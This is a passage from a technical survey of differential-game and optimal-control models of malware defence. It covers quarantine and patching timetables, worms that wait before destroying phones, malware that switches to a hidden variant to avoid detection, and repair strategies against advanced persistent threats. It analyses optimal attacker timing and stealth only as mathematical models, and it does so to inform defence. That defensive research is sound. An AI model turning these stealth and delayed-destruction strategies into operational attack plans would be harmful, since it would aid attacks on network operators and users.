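An operator therefore needs to know how the cost changes at low effort. A repair team that must be called out and paid for a full shift has a concave cost, so using it at half capacity makes little sense. Refusing calls probably has a convex cost, so a real quarantine should probably be relaxed in steps rather than all at once.

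Gradual easing also depends on the game ending at a fixed time. Lu and colleagues, whose defender uses benign worms to win computers back, consider a race to control a given share of the network, in which the defender minimises the time taken plus the cost of the effort. With a linear cost, the defender should use full effort until reaching the target. With a quadratic cost, the best effort is constant and may be below the maximum. For example, if the defender's power to retake computers can range from 0 to 1, the attacker's is 0.25, and a day at full effort costs as much as four days of delay, the best effort is about 81% throughout.

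### When the rates are wrong

The 2011 timetable has the same shape for any values of the rates, but its threshold times depend on them. In the one-variable example, if the worm spreads 20% faster than the defender thought, stopping on day 6.64 as planned leads to damage of 1,911, far above the 1,289 that the saddle point seemed to guarantee. A defender who knew the true rate would stop on day 7.83 and suffer 1,576. If the worm spreads 20% slower, the planned stop leads to damage of 1,154, and the best possible result is 1,059.

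The mistake costs 335 in the first case and 95 in the second. Stopping too early lets the infection grow exponentially, while stopping too late adds only the daily cost of cleaning. A defender who is unsure of the rate should therefore favour stopping later.

*Dispatch then Stop* assumes that the attack rates are constant and that the defender knows them exactly, and it presents its results as a bound on how well any defence can do. For quarantine that works by adjusting communication range, Khouzani and colleagues report that varying the range over time clearly outperformed a fixed range in their computations and tolerated errors in the estimated rates. In their simulations of the 2011 game, differences between the phones' clocks raised the damage by less than 9%.

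### Defence without an end

A defender can stop for good if the effects of the defence last, as in the phone game, where a patched phone is immune for the rest of the game. If cleaned machines can catch the malware again, the defender has to keep acting to hold infection at the same level.

Take the SIS equation from the first section, let the defender set the recovery rate, and keep the worm's behaviour fixed. With z again for the value of all infected nodes together, the equations combine to give

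dz/dt = I (βz − c_I)

In the one-variable example, z could only fall, but here it falls only while it is below c_I/β. If nothing counts after the horizon, z ends at zero and must fall throughout the game, so the defender still stops once. But the stopping time now shifts with the horizon. If full effort can contain the infection but not eradicate it, extending a long game by a month extends the defence by about a month.

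A terminal cost can reverse the order. If infected nodes cost so much at the end that z finishes above c_I/β, then z rises throughout, and the best plan may be to wait and then clean at full effort just before the end. For example, an IT department might wipe its machines in the week before an audit, because machines wiped earlier would catch the malware again before they were counted. This is one of the few cases here in which effort should rise over time.

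The problem is harder on a network where each node has its own infection probability. According to the survey *Analysis and Control of Epidemics* (2015), many optimal-control studies arrive at a bang-bang defence with at most one switch, but the case of an SIS infection on a network with time-varying recovery rates was still unsolved. The one-switch result did hold for a linear version of the equations, which, like the one-variable example, ignores that the worm runs short of uninfected nodes.

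Ghosh and Kumar give a condition for keeping malware out permanently when immunity fades and new vulnerable devices keep arriving. With their illustrative rates and no vaccination of clean devices, a small outbreak dies out only if treatment clears infected devices at a rate above about 0.068 per unit of time. Vaccinating clean devices at a rate of 0.1 lowers this threshold to about 0.035. Both treatment and vaccination must continue, because protected devices become vulnerable again after 240 units of time on average.

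Lu and colleagues work out how much permanent effort is worthwhile. Each computer belongs to either the defender or the attacker, and each side can keep taking computers from the other. The game has no end, but the defender discounts the future, so a loss next month counts for less than one today. In the version with a fixed attack, the defender weighs the share of computers lost against the effort of retaking them.

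The cost is linear, so one would expect a bang-bang defence. But the switching function can settle at zero and stay there, which the steadily changing values in the phone game rule out. The defender then works at exactly the strength that matches the attacker's. This can happen at two levels of the defender's share i, the solutions of

i (1 − i) = kρ/(a − b)

Here k is the daily cost of full effort, ρ is the discount rate, and a and b are the defender's highest and lowest power. Losing the entire network costs 1 a day. If a = 1, b = 0, the attacker's power is 0.5, k = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2 per day, the levels are 11% and 89%.

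A defender with a share between the two should use full effort until it reaches 89%, then hold it there at half effort indefinitely. A defender who starts above 89% should let the share fall to that level, because keeping or winning back the last 11% would cost more than it is worth. Lu and colleagues call this settling for "good enough" security. Holding 89% costs 0.36 a day, a discounted total of 1.8, while abandoning the network from the same point would cost about 2.5.

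Lu and colleagues conclude that the defender should give up only when its share is below the lower level, but this is not true in general. The two levels depend on k and ρ only through their product, so they stay at 11% and 89% if effort costs four times as much (k = 2) and the discount rate is a quarter as high (ρ = 0.05). Holding 89% of the network then costs 1.11 a day (0.11 for the lost computers and 1.00 for the effort), while losing the whole network costs at most 1.00 a day. The defender would therefore do better to give up this form of defence even when it holds 89% of the computers. Before committing to a steady defence, the defender has to compare its total cost with that of surrender, because the switching function tests only small changes in effort.

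## When the attacker spreads, hides or destroys

In the phone game, the attacker controls only the killing rate k, and has to weigh the immediate harm of killing a phone against the further use of a live one that a patch may soon heal. Khouzani and colleagues explain that the best time to start killing depends on the attacker's motive. An attacker who wants to steal should wait, but not so long that the phones recover. One who wants to disable as many phones as possible should start once the worm has infected a sizeable number.

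### Spread first, then destroy

Suppose that the worm has already infected every phone and that the patch can't remove it. An infected phone adds 10 an hour to the network's losses, while a dead phone adds nothing per hour but 50 at the end of the four-hour game. At full speed, the worm kills each phone at a rate of one per hour, so a phone lasts an hour on average.

The worm does the most damage by waiting 2 hours 12 minutes and then killing phones at full speed. Five sixths of the phones die before the end, and the damage averages 72 per phone, compared with 59 if the worm kills from the start and 40 if it never kills. It can't wait until the very end to start because killing phones takes time.

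If a patch heals infected phones, the worm should start killing phones earlier. At a healing rate of 0.1 per hour it should start after 1 hour 44 minutes, and at 0.2 or more it should start at once. The patch still reduces the damage, to 58 per phone at a rate of 0.1 and to 40 at a rate of 0.5, so earlier deaths after a patch do not mean that the patch made things worse.

Khouzani and colleagues prove that, at a saddle point, a worm that is still spreading kills no phones until a threshold time and kills at the maximum rate from then on. The result holds when dead phones count only by their final number, not by how long they have been dead (c_D = 0), and when patches protect clean phones but cannot heal infected ones (q = 0).

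The proof follows the attacker's gain from killing a phone, w = λ_D − λ_I, which is the shadow price of a dead phone minus that of an infected one. The worm kills while w is positive. From the price equations,

dw/dt = c_I − c_D + (λ_I − λ_S) b r S − q m p λ_I + k w

The terms describe what happens to an infected phone while the worm waits. The phone does c_I of damage an hour and infects other phones, but the attacker forgoes the hourly damage c_D from a dead phone and may lose the infected one to a patch. Under the two conditions, the terms with c_D and q disappear. Whenever w is zero, the last term disappears too, and the two that remain are positive. So w can cross zero only upwards, and at most once. At the horizon w equals C_D, the terminal charge for a dead phone, so the killing phase comes last. If C_D were also zero, the worm would gain nothing from killing phones and would never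 start.

The same argument works without assuming c_D = 0, as long as a dead phone causes no more loss per hour than an infected one, which is plausible when the attacker wants data. The argument also doesn't depend on how the defender chose the levels of quarantine and patching, so the best attack on any fixed timetable of these levels has this shape, even if the game has no open-loop saddle point.

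### Why the killing can pause

The most damaging attack can still have a single switch when patches heal infected phones. *Maximum Damage Malware Attack in Mobile Wireless Networks*, an earlier study by Khouzani, Sarkar and Altman, has the attacker as its only decision-maker, and the network's rates of immunisation and healing follow fixed rules. Hourly damage grows faster than the number of infected phones, and dead phones again count only at the end. The best attack still waits and then kills at the maximum rate.

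Their proof depends on the defence not changing with time. The Hamiltonian H then keeps the same value throughout the game, and that value is positive. In the notation of the phone game, with the defence running at a constant level, the equation for w at a moment when w is zero becomes

I dw/dt = H + λ_S m S

Both terms on the right are positive, so w can again cross zero only upwards.

This argument fails if the defence stops partway through. In the example with every phone infected, suppose the patch heals phones at a rate of 0.5 per hour for two hours and then the base stations stop sending it. The worm should kill phones from the start, pause after 1 hour 52 minutes, and resume at 2 hours 12 minutes. Shortly before patching ends, an infected phone is likely to stay infected until it ends, and the worm can then use the phone safely for a while. The pause adds less than 0.1% to the damage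 here, because few infected phones are left by then.

Khouzani and colleagues found a similar pattern when they computed a solution for a case of the 2011 game that breaks both conditions of their theorem. The game lasts four hours and starts with 30% of the phones infected. Each dead phone adds 20 an hour to the cost and each infected phone adds 10, with no terminal cost. Patches are equally effective at healing infected phones and immunising clean ones. The worm kills phones from the start. Around the time the network stops refusing calls, the worm stops killing and spreads to the clean phones it can now reach. Soon afterwards it starts killing again.

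The contact rate they list for this example, 0.109 per hour, is probably the rate for each pair of phones. It can't be the b of the equations, because with b that low, refusing calls would never be worth its cost of 15 an hour, yet the computed defence does refuse them. Multiplying 0.109 by the 41 phones in one of their simulated networks gives 4.5 an hour, which matches the rate that Khouzani and Sarkar use for a network of the same size.

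The paper doesn't report how much damage the pause adds, but a simpler model shows what it depends on. The model keeps the costs of 10 and 20 an hour and assumes a network so large that the worm never runs short of clean phones. For the first two hours, a quarantine blocks all new infections, and a patch heals infected phones at a rate of one per hour. After the quarantine, each infected phone infects two others an hour. The worm can kill at a rate of one per hour.

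If patching ends with the quarantine, the best attack is to kill phones for 29 minutes, keep the surviving ones alive until 33 minutes before the end, and then kill again. At the start, a dead phone will add 80 to the damage, and an infected one will probably be healed before it can spread the worm. By the time the quarantine ends, an infected phone is worth 286 to the attacker and a dead one 40.

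The table gives the total damage that results from each phone infected at the start, not counting the cost of the defence:

| Attack | Patching ends with the quarantine | Patching continues to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Kill throughout | 42.4 | 40.7 |
| Kill only near the end | 47.3 | 18.3 |
| Kill, pause, then kill again | 53.4 | 41.1 |

The pause raises the damage by 26% over constant killing when both defences end together, but by about 1% when patching continues. The saddle-point defence in the previous section also ends the quarantine first, at least with the figures used there.

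### Saving the battery

Malware can also vary how aggressively it spreads. Khouzani and Sarkar combine transmission range and scanning rate into a single level of effort. More effort drains batteries, and it also speeds up patching because the malware is easier to detect. The attacker gains from infected and dead devices, both during the attack and at the end.

The best attack provably has at most three phases when each extra unit of effort raises the risk of detection by no more than the one before. The malware spreads at full power, then goes quiet while it keeps stealing or altering data, and finally returns to full power to drain the remaining batteries. If the attacker doesn't care how many devices are infected or dead at the end, the final phase disappears.

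In the model, only the share of clean devices can make the advantage of full power over silence change direction. While many devices are clean, the advantage shrinks with time because the best opportunities to spread are being used up. Later it may start to grow again. Since the share of clean devices never rises, this reversal can happen only once, so the advantage crosses zero at most twice.

An attacker who values dead devices highly enough does best by using full power throughout. This holds once the value of a dead device relative to an infected one, both by the hour and at the end, reaches 1 + h/b, where h is the rate at which patches heal devices at full power and b is the rate at which batteries run out. If healing is a quarter as fast as battery drain, the threshold is 1.25. Khouzani and Sarkar found this result surprising, because full power also speeds up detection and kills devices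 that could have spread the malware.

In the model with a separate killing rate, the malware must instead stay within an energy budget that would last an infected device the whole game. The best spreading effort starts at its maximum and never rises. It declines gradually if energy use is a convex function of effort and drops abruptly if it is concave. The proof of the gradual decline requires devices to recover at least as fast as the malware can spread, but the computed examples showed the same pattern without that condition. The malware doesn't need a final burst of power because it can kill devices by other means.

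In both studies, the defence follows rules that the attacker knows in advance. A defender who sped up patching on a timetable could change the order of the phases, as the end of patching does in the phone example. It is an open question whether the three-phase attack would still hold against such a defender. *GTI-mSEMP Framework* also has the attacker reply to a fixed defence, but the two sides compete over the reproduction number, so the game does not cover the timing of destruction.

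### Staying out of sight

The phone game starts after the worm has been discovered, so the worm's author gains nothing by hiding. *Visibility-Aware Optimal Contagion of Malware Epidemics* (Eshghi, Sarkar and Venkatesh, 2015) studies the earlier period, when the network has no patch and only unusual traffic can reveal the malware. The paper cites Regin, malware that had been operating since at least 2008 but was discovered only in 2014.

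In their model, the attacker directly controls a small, fixed share of the nodes. When one of these meets a clean node, it can pass on one of two versions of the malware. The spreading version infects further nodes, and its traffic is visible. The hidden version does the same harm to its host but spreads no further. With Z for the share of nodes carrying the spreading version and P for the share carrying the hidden one, the attacker maximises

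∫ from 0 to T of [f(Z + P) − g(Z)] dt

where f is the benefit from infected nodes and g is the penalty for being visible. Each extra infected node adds no more benefit than the last, and each extra visible node adds at least as much penalty.

The attacker's best plan is to pass on only the visible, spreading version until a threshold time, and only the hidden version afterwards. The model also allows mixtures of the two, but they are never better. This result isn't obvious in advance, because an early visible infection has more time to spread but also more time to attract attention. The best plan still has a single switch if the attacker's nodes can convert visible infections into hidden ones, and the conversions begin at the same threshold. In the numerical examples, the best constant mixture did about 10% less damage than the plan with a switch, and being able to convert infections increased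 the damage by up to another 10%.

The switch would be hard for a defender to see, because nodes that already carry the spreading version keep spreading it and the visible share keeps growing. In one example, the attacker controls 1% of the nodes, and a node with the spreading version infects clean ones at half the rate of a node the attacker controls. Once more than 2% of the network carries the spreading version, those nodes cause more new infections than the attacker's own. Even if the attacker converts visible nodes at the rate assumed in that example, the visible share doesn't start to fall until only about 1% of the network is still clean.

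Eshghi and colleagues also let the network react by reducing contact between nodes as the visible share rises. There is still a single switch under both families of reaction rule they consider, one linear and the other a smooth cut-off around a threshold. In their simulations, errors of up to 40% in the network's estimate of the visible share changed the damage by only about 5%. But the attacker knows the rule, and the defender cannot revise it. They leave patching, and a game in which the defender also optimises, to future work.

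### Defending against a quiet infection

These results give a defender little reason to be reassured by malware that seems harmless. In the example where the worm waits 2 hours 12 minutes, an infected phone causes damage of 10 an hour during the wait. A defender who assumed this rate would continue would expect damage of 40 per phone over the whole game, but the actual figure is 72. Khouzani and colleagues likewise warn, from their one-sided study, that apparently harmless malware may be building up a stock of hosts.

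A longer quiet period is no better evidence. In that example, the attacker kills phones only in the last 1 hour 48 minutes of the game, however long the game is. An attacker who planned for a month would leave the phones working for almost the whole month. The defender can't observe the attacker's horizon, so after a week without destruction, they still can't tell a thief from a vandal who is waiting.

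Removing the malware from infected machines limits the threat. A patch that only immunises clean machines slows the spread but leaves every infected machine available for the attacker to destroy later, which is why waiting is safe for the attacker under the 2011 theorem. Healing makes waiting risky, but it also costs money, so more healing is not always better. In the one-sided study, Khouzani and colleagues set the immunisation and healing rates equal and tried values from 0.10 to 0.37. Higher rates always reduced the damage from the worst attack, but once they added a charge for recovery, the rate with the lowest total cost was between 0.19 and 0.34, depending on how damage grew with the number of infected phones.

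The defender does better to end a quarantine when a sample of inspected machines suggests that few are still infected, rather than when the damage stops. A rule such as "reopen after two hours without a dead phone" would favour a worm that waits before destroying phones. If the defender can't estimate how many machines are infected and has to follow a timetable, patching should continue after communication returns to normal.

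At a saddle point, the defender's timetable already allows for the attacker's best response, so a pause in the computed attack does not mean that the defender reopened too early. A longer quarantine would do more harm through refused calls than it prevented. Reopening too early is a greater risk when the timetable was designed against a worm that kills at a constant rate. Such a worm has fewer live phones left when the quarantine ends than one that stops killing in time to use the reopening, so the defender would underestimate the damage from lifting the restrictions.

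## Which parts of the network to defend

All the timetables so far apply the same effort across the whole network. When most contact stays within an office or a neighbourhood, the infection reaches different places at different times, so a uniform defence puts too much effort into some places and too little into others.

To see how much damage a uniform plan can add, suppose the network in the one-variable example is split into two offices that do not infect each other, each with its own cleaning team at 75 a day. If all 100 infected nodes are in office A, a uniform plan keeps both teams working until day 6.64 and the damage is 1,289, the same as for the undivided network. If only office A's team works, and stops on day 7.09, the damage is 776. If office A has 90 infected nodes and office B has 10, the best separate plans stop on days 7.02 and 5.59 and reduce the damage by only 4% compared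 with the uniform plan. Ten infected nodes multiply at the same rate as ninety, so office B still needs most of the cleaning it would get under that plan. Most of the reduction in damage comes from knowing which offices have no infected nodes.

Treating each part separately also makes the problem larger, because a network with eight offices needs eight control paths instead of one. If each office has a susceptible and an infected share, the solver has to find 16 states and 16 shadow prices. We also can't rule out in advance a control path that switches on and off many times.

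### A stopping time for each region

In a model of a network whose nodes fall into several types, such as regions, Eshghi and colleagues prove that the paths are much simpler than that. The dispatchers in each region can reach nodes in other regions as well as their own. The defender minimises the total cost of infection and patching, and the cost function for patching may differ between regions.

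In the notation used earlier, full patching by the dispatchers of region i reduces future damage at the rate

P_i = Σ_j m_ij (λ_Sj S_j + q_ij λ_Ij I_j)

The first term in the brackets is the value of immunising clean nodes in region j, and the second is the value of healing infected ones. If an infected node in region j costs c_j per hour, the equations for the states and prices combine to give

dP_i/dt = −Σ_j m_ij [(1 − q_ij) λ_Ij S_j Σ_k b_kj I_k + q_ij I_j (c_j + Σ_k b_jk S_k (λ_Ik − λ_Sk))]

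(Eshghi and colleagues print 1 + q_ij instead of 1 − q_ij at this step, but the slip does not affect the result.) As in the phone game, no term in the brackets is negative, so P_i can only fall, and it reaches zero at the horizon.

The theorem follows from this. If a region's patching cost is concave, its dispatchers work at full effort until a stopping time specific to that region, then stop for good. If the cost is strictly convex, they start at or below full effort and reduce their effort continuously. When all the costs are concave, finding eight control paths therefore reduces to finding eight stopping times. Eshghi and colleagues assume without proof that an optimal plan exists.

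The shape of a region's path depends only on its own cost function. Eshghi and colleagues call this somewhat counter-intuitive, since patching in one region changes the epidemic in all the others. It happens because the patching efforts cancel out of the formula for dP_i/dt. The other regions' efforts affect when P_i falls below the cost of patching, but they cannot make P_i rise. The result for concave costs also holds if dispatchers pay for each delivery, as long as a patch's success in healing an infected node depends only on that node's type.

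The theorem also covers patches that recipients pass on. A recovered node then has a shadow price of its own, because it hands out patches, but each region's path keeps the same shape. If costs are linear or convex, a defender who allows forwarding can reproduce any plan without forwarding by lowering each dispatcher's effort as the number of dispatchers grows. Forwarding therefore cannot raise the minimum cost, as long as nobody tampers with the patches. A small, known set of dispatchers is easier to secure than a growing one, so Eshghi and colleagues recommend forwarding only if nodes can reliably check that a patch is genuine.

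### Lines, stars and complete networks

Eshghi and colleagues computed the stopping times for several layouts in which the infection starts in one region and recipients do not pass patches on. One layout is a line of ten regions, each in contact only with its neighbours, with the infection starting at one end. If the patch heals infected nodes as well as immunising clean ones, the region where the infection started patches for longest, and the others stop earlier the farther they are from it. If the patch only immunises, a region in the middle patches for longest, because the malware soon infects most of the nodes near the source that a patch could have protected and hardly reaches the far end before the horizon.

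This second reason depends on the horizon. The calculation includes no penalty for an infection that is about to reach the last region when the game ends, so a longer game or a terminal cost would probably keep the distant regions patching for longer. More contact between regions has a similar effect. It also brings the stopping times under a healing patch closer together, because the regions soon look alike.

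In a star, each outer region has contact with the centre but not with the other outer regions. The infection starts in one outer region, with 60% of its nodes infected. If the patch heals infected nodes, the centre patches for longest, because an infected node there can infect nodes in every region. If the patch only immunises clean nodes, the centre stops patching before the outer regions do, because contact with all of them quickly leaves it with few clean nodes.

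Suppose that at some moment the centre is 20% clean and 60% infected, and an outer region is 60% clean and 20% infected. Let a clean node have a price of 4 and an infected one a price of 10 in both regions, and ignore patches that cross between them. A patch that only immunises is worth 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 in the centre and 2.4 in the outer region. A patch that also heals is worth 0.8 + 10 × 0.6 = 6.8 in the centre and 4.4 in the outer region. Patching is therefore worth more in the outer region if patches only immunise, and more in the centre if they also heal.

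Eshghi and colleagues compared the two ways of distributing patches on complete networks, in which every region has contact with every other. With up to 11 regions, forwarding was as much as 60% more efficient. The gain is large in these networks because the patch can spread along as many routes as the malware.

They also compared their plan with simpler ones on lines of two to five regions, using patches that heal and that recipients pass on. With five regions, they report that it beats the best constant plan by 40% and a plan based on homogeneous mixing by 100%. These figures must mean that the other plans cost 1.4 and 2 times as much, since a 100% cut would leave no cost. Their plan, with its separate stopping times, therefore costs about 29% less than the constant plan and 50% less than the homogeneous-mixing plan.

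One stopping time for the whole network did better than a separate constant effort in each region when there were few regions, but worse when there were many. A defender who can optimize only timing or placement should therefore choose timing in a small or well-mixed network and placement in a large, spread-out one.

Only the defender optimises in this model, and the malware's contact rates are constants that the defender knows. The formula for dP_i/dt would still hold if the contact rates varied on a fixed schedule, so the defender's best response would have the same shape, but the stopping times would change. The theorem gives no bound on the damage from an attacker who knows the stopping times and keeps the malware quiet until a valuable region stops patching.

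### Intruders who move between machines

A worm attacks any machine it can reach. An *advanced persistent threat* is a well-funded group that targets one organisation, breaks into a few of its machines and moves from there to others, often stealing data for months. Against such a group, the defender has to decide which individual machines to protect and which to clean.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Defending against the advanced persistent threat*, use one equation per machine. With x_i again for the probability that machine i is compromised,

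dx_i/dt = (1 − x_i)(a_i + β Σ_j w_ij x_j)/p_i − s_i x_i

Here a_i is the intruder's effort against machine i from outside, and w_ij is 1 if machine j has access to machine i and 0 otherwise. At every moment, the defender chooses how much to spend on prevention, p_i, and recovery, s_i, for each machine. Doubling p_i halves the rate at which the intruder compromises machine i. A compromised machine causes a loss of d_i per unit of time, where d_i is the number of machines it has access to, and the defender minimises this loss plus all spending.

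Li and colleagues prove that a best plan exists and derive the conditions it must meet. Recovery runs at its maximum on any machine for which λ_i x_i is above 1 and at its minimum where it is below 1. Prevention is graded, because each further unit helps less:

p_i = √(λ_i (a_i + β Σ_j w_ij x_j)(1 − x_i))

within the limits on spending. The defender therefore prevents hardest on valuable machines that are probably still secure, and recovers valuable machines that are probably compromised.

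They tested the plan on two computer-generated networks of 100 machines, one with a few highly connected hubs and one made up of local clusters with some long-distance links, and on a third network taken from real data. On all three networks, it did much better than three constant plans. They do not report whether those three included the best constant plan, which would be a fairer comparison.

The network also has little effect under these settings. Outside attack has strength 0.1 on every machine, while β is 0.001. In the two networks of 100 machines, a machine would face a threat of only 0.099 from inside even if all 99 others were compromised and could reach it. Those two tests therefore mainly cover break-ins from outside, and provide little evidence about an intruder moving between machines.

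We can estimate the best spending for a long campaign at these settings by ignoring the weak spread between machines and keeping spending constant. Machine i's probability of compromise then settles at a_i/(a_i + p_i s_i). Spending can range from 0.1 to 0.7 on each activity. For a machine with access to one other, the best choice is the minimum on both, which leaves it compromised 91% of the time. With access to two others, the best choice is about 0.45 on each, and the machine is compromised a third of the time. With access to five or more, it is the maximum on both, and the machine is compromised 17% of the time.

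The plan favours well-connected machines. This is almost inevitable because the model sets the loss from each machine equal to its number of connections, d_i. A poorly connected laptop that held the organisation's most valuable files would get almost no defence. The operator should replace d_i in the loss with an estimate of what each machine is worth.

The formula also explains a result in *Security evaluation of cyber networks under advanced persistent threats* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2017), which studies constant effort over an unlimited time. In simulations of 504 combinations of six-machine network, attack and defence, the fewest machines were compromised when the defender divided spending about equally between prevention and recovery. In this model, too, the long-run state depends on the two efforts only through their product, which is largest for a given budget when the efforts are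 equal. The simulated result therefore follows from the assumed equation, and the advice to split spending equally depends on the assumption that doubling prevention halves the break-in rate.

They also prove that every extra link between machines raises the long-run share of machines compromised. Removing unneeded access therefore lowers this share for any fixed allocation of effort, though the model leaves out the value of the work that links make possible. Li and colleagues found that damage rose rapidly as links in their clustered networks became more random. They conclude that random links are better, but their aim is to minimise damage, so the result supports the opposite conclusion.

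### Dividing a fixed repair capacity

In both of these models the intruder's outside effort is fixed. *Effective repair strategy against advanced persistent threat* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) turns the problem into a differential game. After identifying an intrusion, the organisation must divide its repair resources among machines that may be compromised, while the attacker chooses a strategy to maximise its own benefit. The links between machines can change over time. The organisation's loss need not equal the attacker's gain, so the solution is a Nash equilibrium rather than a saddle point.

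A simplified zero-sum game shows how the two sides would choose their targets. Suppose the defender can divide a total repair rate B among the machines, and the attacker can divide a total break-in rate A:

dx_i/dt = (1 − x_i)(a_i + β Σ_j w_ij x_j) − s_i x_i, with Σ s_i ≤ B and Σ a_i ≤ A

Each unit of repair on machine i reduces future damage at rate λ_i x_i, and each unit of attack raises it at rate λ_i (1 − x_i). Each side should put its next unit on the machine where it changes future damage the most.

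Suppose a server has a shadow price of 50 and a 10% probability of compromise, while a laptop has a price of 10 and a probability of 80%. Repair is worth 50 × 0.1 = 5 on the server and 10 × 0.8 = 8 on the laptop, so the repair team works on the laptop. Attack is worth 50 × 0.9 = 45 on the server and 10 × 0.2 = 2 on the laptop, so the attacker targets the server. If the prices stay the same, the team keeps working on the laptop until the two repair values are equal, either because the laptop's probability of compromise has fallen to 50% or because the server's has risen far enough. The team then has to divide its time to keep the values equal. A team with fixed capacity can therefore end up dividing its effort gradually even though the cost is linear.

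Yang and colleagues call the solutions they compute *potential* Nash equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies that satisfy the equations derived for an equilibrium but may not be one. (The term is unrelated to "potential games", in which a single function tracks every player's incentives.) They compared each candidate with many randomly generated attack and repair strategies, and concluded from this that it was a true equilibrium.

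Such a test can expose a false solution. In the costly-attack game, where the only candidate was not a saddle point, an attack at constant half effort scores about −149 against the computed defence, before the cost of cleaning, while the computed attack scores −162. A random search would probably find an attack as good as the half-effort one, but would be unlikely to find the best reply, which attacks only in the first fourteen hours and scores 71.

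The problem grows with the number of machines. If a program draws the effort on each of a hundred machines at random, nearly every draw spreads the attack fairly evenly, and almost none concentrates it on one server. Passing the test is therefore evidence for an equilibrium but not a proof. Searching for each side's best reply to the other, as described earlier for saddle points, would be a stronger check.

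### When the connections change

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Repair Strategy Against Advanced Persistent Threats Under Time-Varying Networks*, deal with networks of vehicles, drones or satellites, whose links change during the attack. They divide the game into periods with a fixed set of links in each. A machine can be healthy, mildly compromised, severely compromised or in quarantine, where it has no links at all. With H_i, M_i and V_i for the probabilities of the first three, healthy machines become compromised at the rate

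H_i [a_i + α_i Σ_j w_ij(t)(M_j + V_j)]

Mild cases can become severe, the defender quarantines severe ones, and quarantined machines return to service after repair.

The method ranks machines before it plans the repairs. A machine's rank depends on its position in the network (including how many shortest routes pass through it), how much removing it would slow the spread, and how much service the network would lose without it. The ranking also accounts for links in later periods, so a machine that is isolated now but about to become a bridge can already rank high. The defender therefore needs a schedule of the coming changes, which is plausible for satellites in known orbits but much less so for cars.

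Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated networks of 100 machines, aiming to keep service at or above 80% of its normal level. They compared it with one method that quarantines every suspicious machine and another that repairs machines without isolating any. The changes in the third network came from an attack-and-defence exercise platform at Xi'an Jiaotong University.

| Network | Measure | Wang and colleagues | Quarantine all suspects | Repair without isolation |
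|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed links | Resources used | 13.4% | 15.2% | 13.5% |
| | Time with enough service | 100% | 43% | 86% |
| Periodic changes | Resources used | 9.6% | 14.5% | 15.1% |
| | Time with enough service | 100% | 42% | 67% |
| General changes | Resources used | 11.4% | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| | Time with enough service | 100% | 58% | 67% |

The new method uses clearly fewer resources than its rivals only when the links change periodically. With fixed links, repair without isolation uses almost the same amount, and with general changes the quarantine method uses less. The perfect service figures are less impressive than they look, because the new method must meet a service minimum, while the rivals come from work that, according to Wang and colleagues, ignores the effect of defence on service. The rivals were also designed for fixed networks, so Wang and colleagues ran them separately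 for each period and averaged the results.

The attacker in this game is greedy, maximising the immediate loss in each period without planning ahead. Wang and colleagues justify this by noting that an intruder sees only part of the network. The assumption excludes the patient attacker of the previous section, who does more damage by waiting. They describe the attacker as controlling how fast mild cases become severe, but in their final calculation the defender's ranking algorithm sets that rate. The strategy they compute therefore solves an optimal control problem and has no guarantee against an attacker who plans ahead.

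### Gateways, routing nodes and sensors

Many organisations concentrate their defence at the boundary with the internet. *GTI-mSEMP Framework*, by Hossain, Calboreanu and Wilson, tests this on a simulated sensor network of 1,000 nodes in three tiers. Gateways connect to outside networks, routing nodes forward traffic inside, and peripheral nodes collect data. Each side has a budget of 1 to divide among the tiers and between two kinds of attack, password guessing and previously unknown exploits. If the attacker spends a and the defender spends d on a given target, the probability of infection is

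a/(a + 5d + 0.02)

At every time step, the defender chooses the division that minimises the reproduction number, assuming the attacker will see it and choose the worst reply. The simulation then uses both choices to advance the epidemic by one step.

In the main run, the gateways' share of the defence budget rises from 0.09 to 0.20. Routing nodes get about 0.47 and peripheral nodes 0.35, and the infection dies out. In a second run, attack effort affects the epidemic's rates more than defence effort does. The gateways' share then falls from 0.23 to 0.12, while routing nodes get 0.40 to 0.47 and peripheral nodes 0.45 to 0.50. The infection settles at about 100 nodes.

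The comparison does not show that stronger attackers always call for less defence at the gateway, because the second run is also three times as long and limits how fast each side can change its allocation. More importantly, the formula for the reproduction number contains no infection between tiers, so it leaves out the main reason to defend a gateway, which is to protect the nodes behind it.

When tiers do not infect one another, the reproduction number of the network is the largest of the three tiers' own reproduction numbers. The attacker therefore gains nothing by dividing its effort between tiers, and its best target can switch from one tier to another when the defender moves a little money. This may be why the solver's answers jumped around in the second run. Hossain and colleagues handled the jumps by moving only 30% of the way towards each new answer.

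The same property favours tiers with many clean nodes. Suppose the gateway, routing and peripheral tiers have 100, 300 and 600 clean nodes, there is one kind of attack, and effort affects only the probability of infection. The defender then does best by giving no effort to the gateways, 27% to the routing nodes and 73% to the peripheral nodes. If an infected gateway could infect the other tiers, defending the gateways would be worth more than their small number suggests.

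The players in a differential game minimise or maximise total damage over the whole horizon, and use shadow prices to value the later effects of acting now. The three-tier model instead solves a leader-follower game at every step, and both sides look only at the current reproduction number. The defender therefore cannot save budget for a later stage, prepare a tier that the infection is about to reach, or stop early because little time is left. In the one-variable example, cleaning reduces the worm's growth rate as much on day 9 as on day 1, but a defender with a ten-day plan stops on day 6.64.

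Repeating the game does let the defence respond to the actual state of the network, as long as the defender can observe it. Hossain and colleagues note that stealthy malware would violate this assumption. By recomputing an open-loop schedule at intervals, the compromise mentioned earlier, the defender would keep most of this advantage and could again plan ahead.

The paper's comparison with fixed allocations does not show that the adaptive defence is better. When both sides use a fixed, equal division of effort, about 455 nodes are still clean at the end. For the adaptive run, the paper gives about 255 in one part and 410 in its summary table. The attacker also adapts only in the adaptive run, so the difference cannot be attributed to the defence alone.

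### Which placement rules recur

In the models with shadow prices, the recurring rule is to direct effort where each unit prevents the most future damage. Where that is depends first on what the defence does to an infected machine. If it heals the machine, infected clusters come first, as in the line with a healing patch and in the division of repair capacity. If it only immunises, the best targets are clean regions that the infection is about to reach. Defenders therefore need to know whether a patch removes the malware before they decide where to send it.

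Defending central nodes first is a less reliable rule. In a star network, the centre patches for longest when the patch heals, but stops before the outer regions when the patch only immunises. In Li and colleagues' model, the organisation's best-connected machines get the most protection because the model counts connections as losses. Wang and colleagues also consider a machine's position, but weigh it against the service lost by isolating the machine.

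The case for defending the gateway is the most sensitive to parameters and assumptions. The three-tier model can't show whether the gateway is worth defending unless it includes infection between tiers. The stopping times for distant regions are also uncertain, since they depend on the horizon, any terminal cost and the amount of contact between regions. An operator who has to estimate these quantities can compute the plan for several values and commit early only to the placements that are the same in every plan.

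## When defenders or insiders act for themselves

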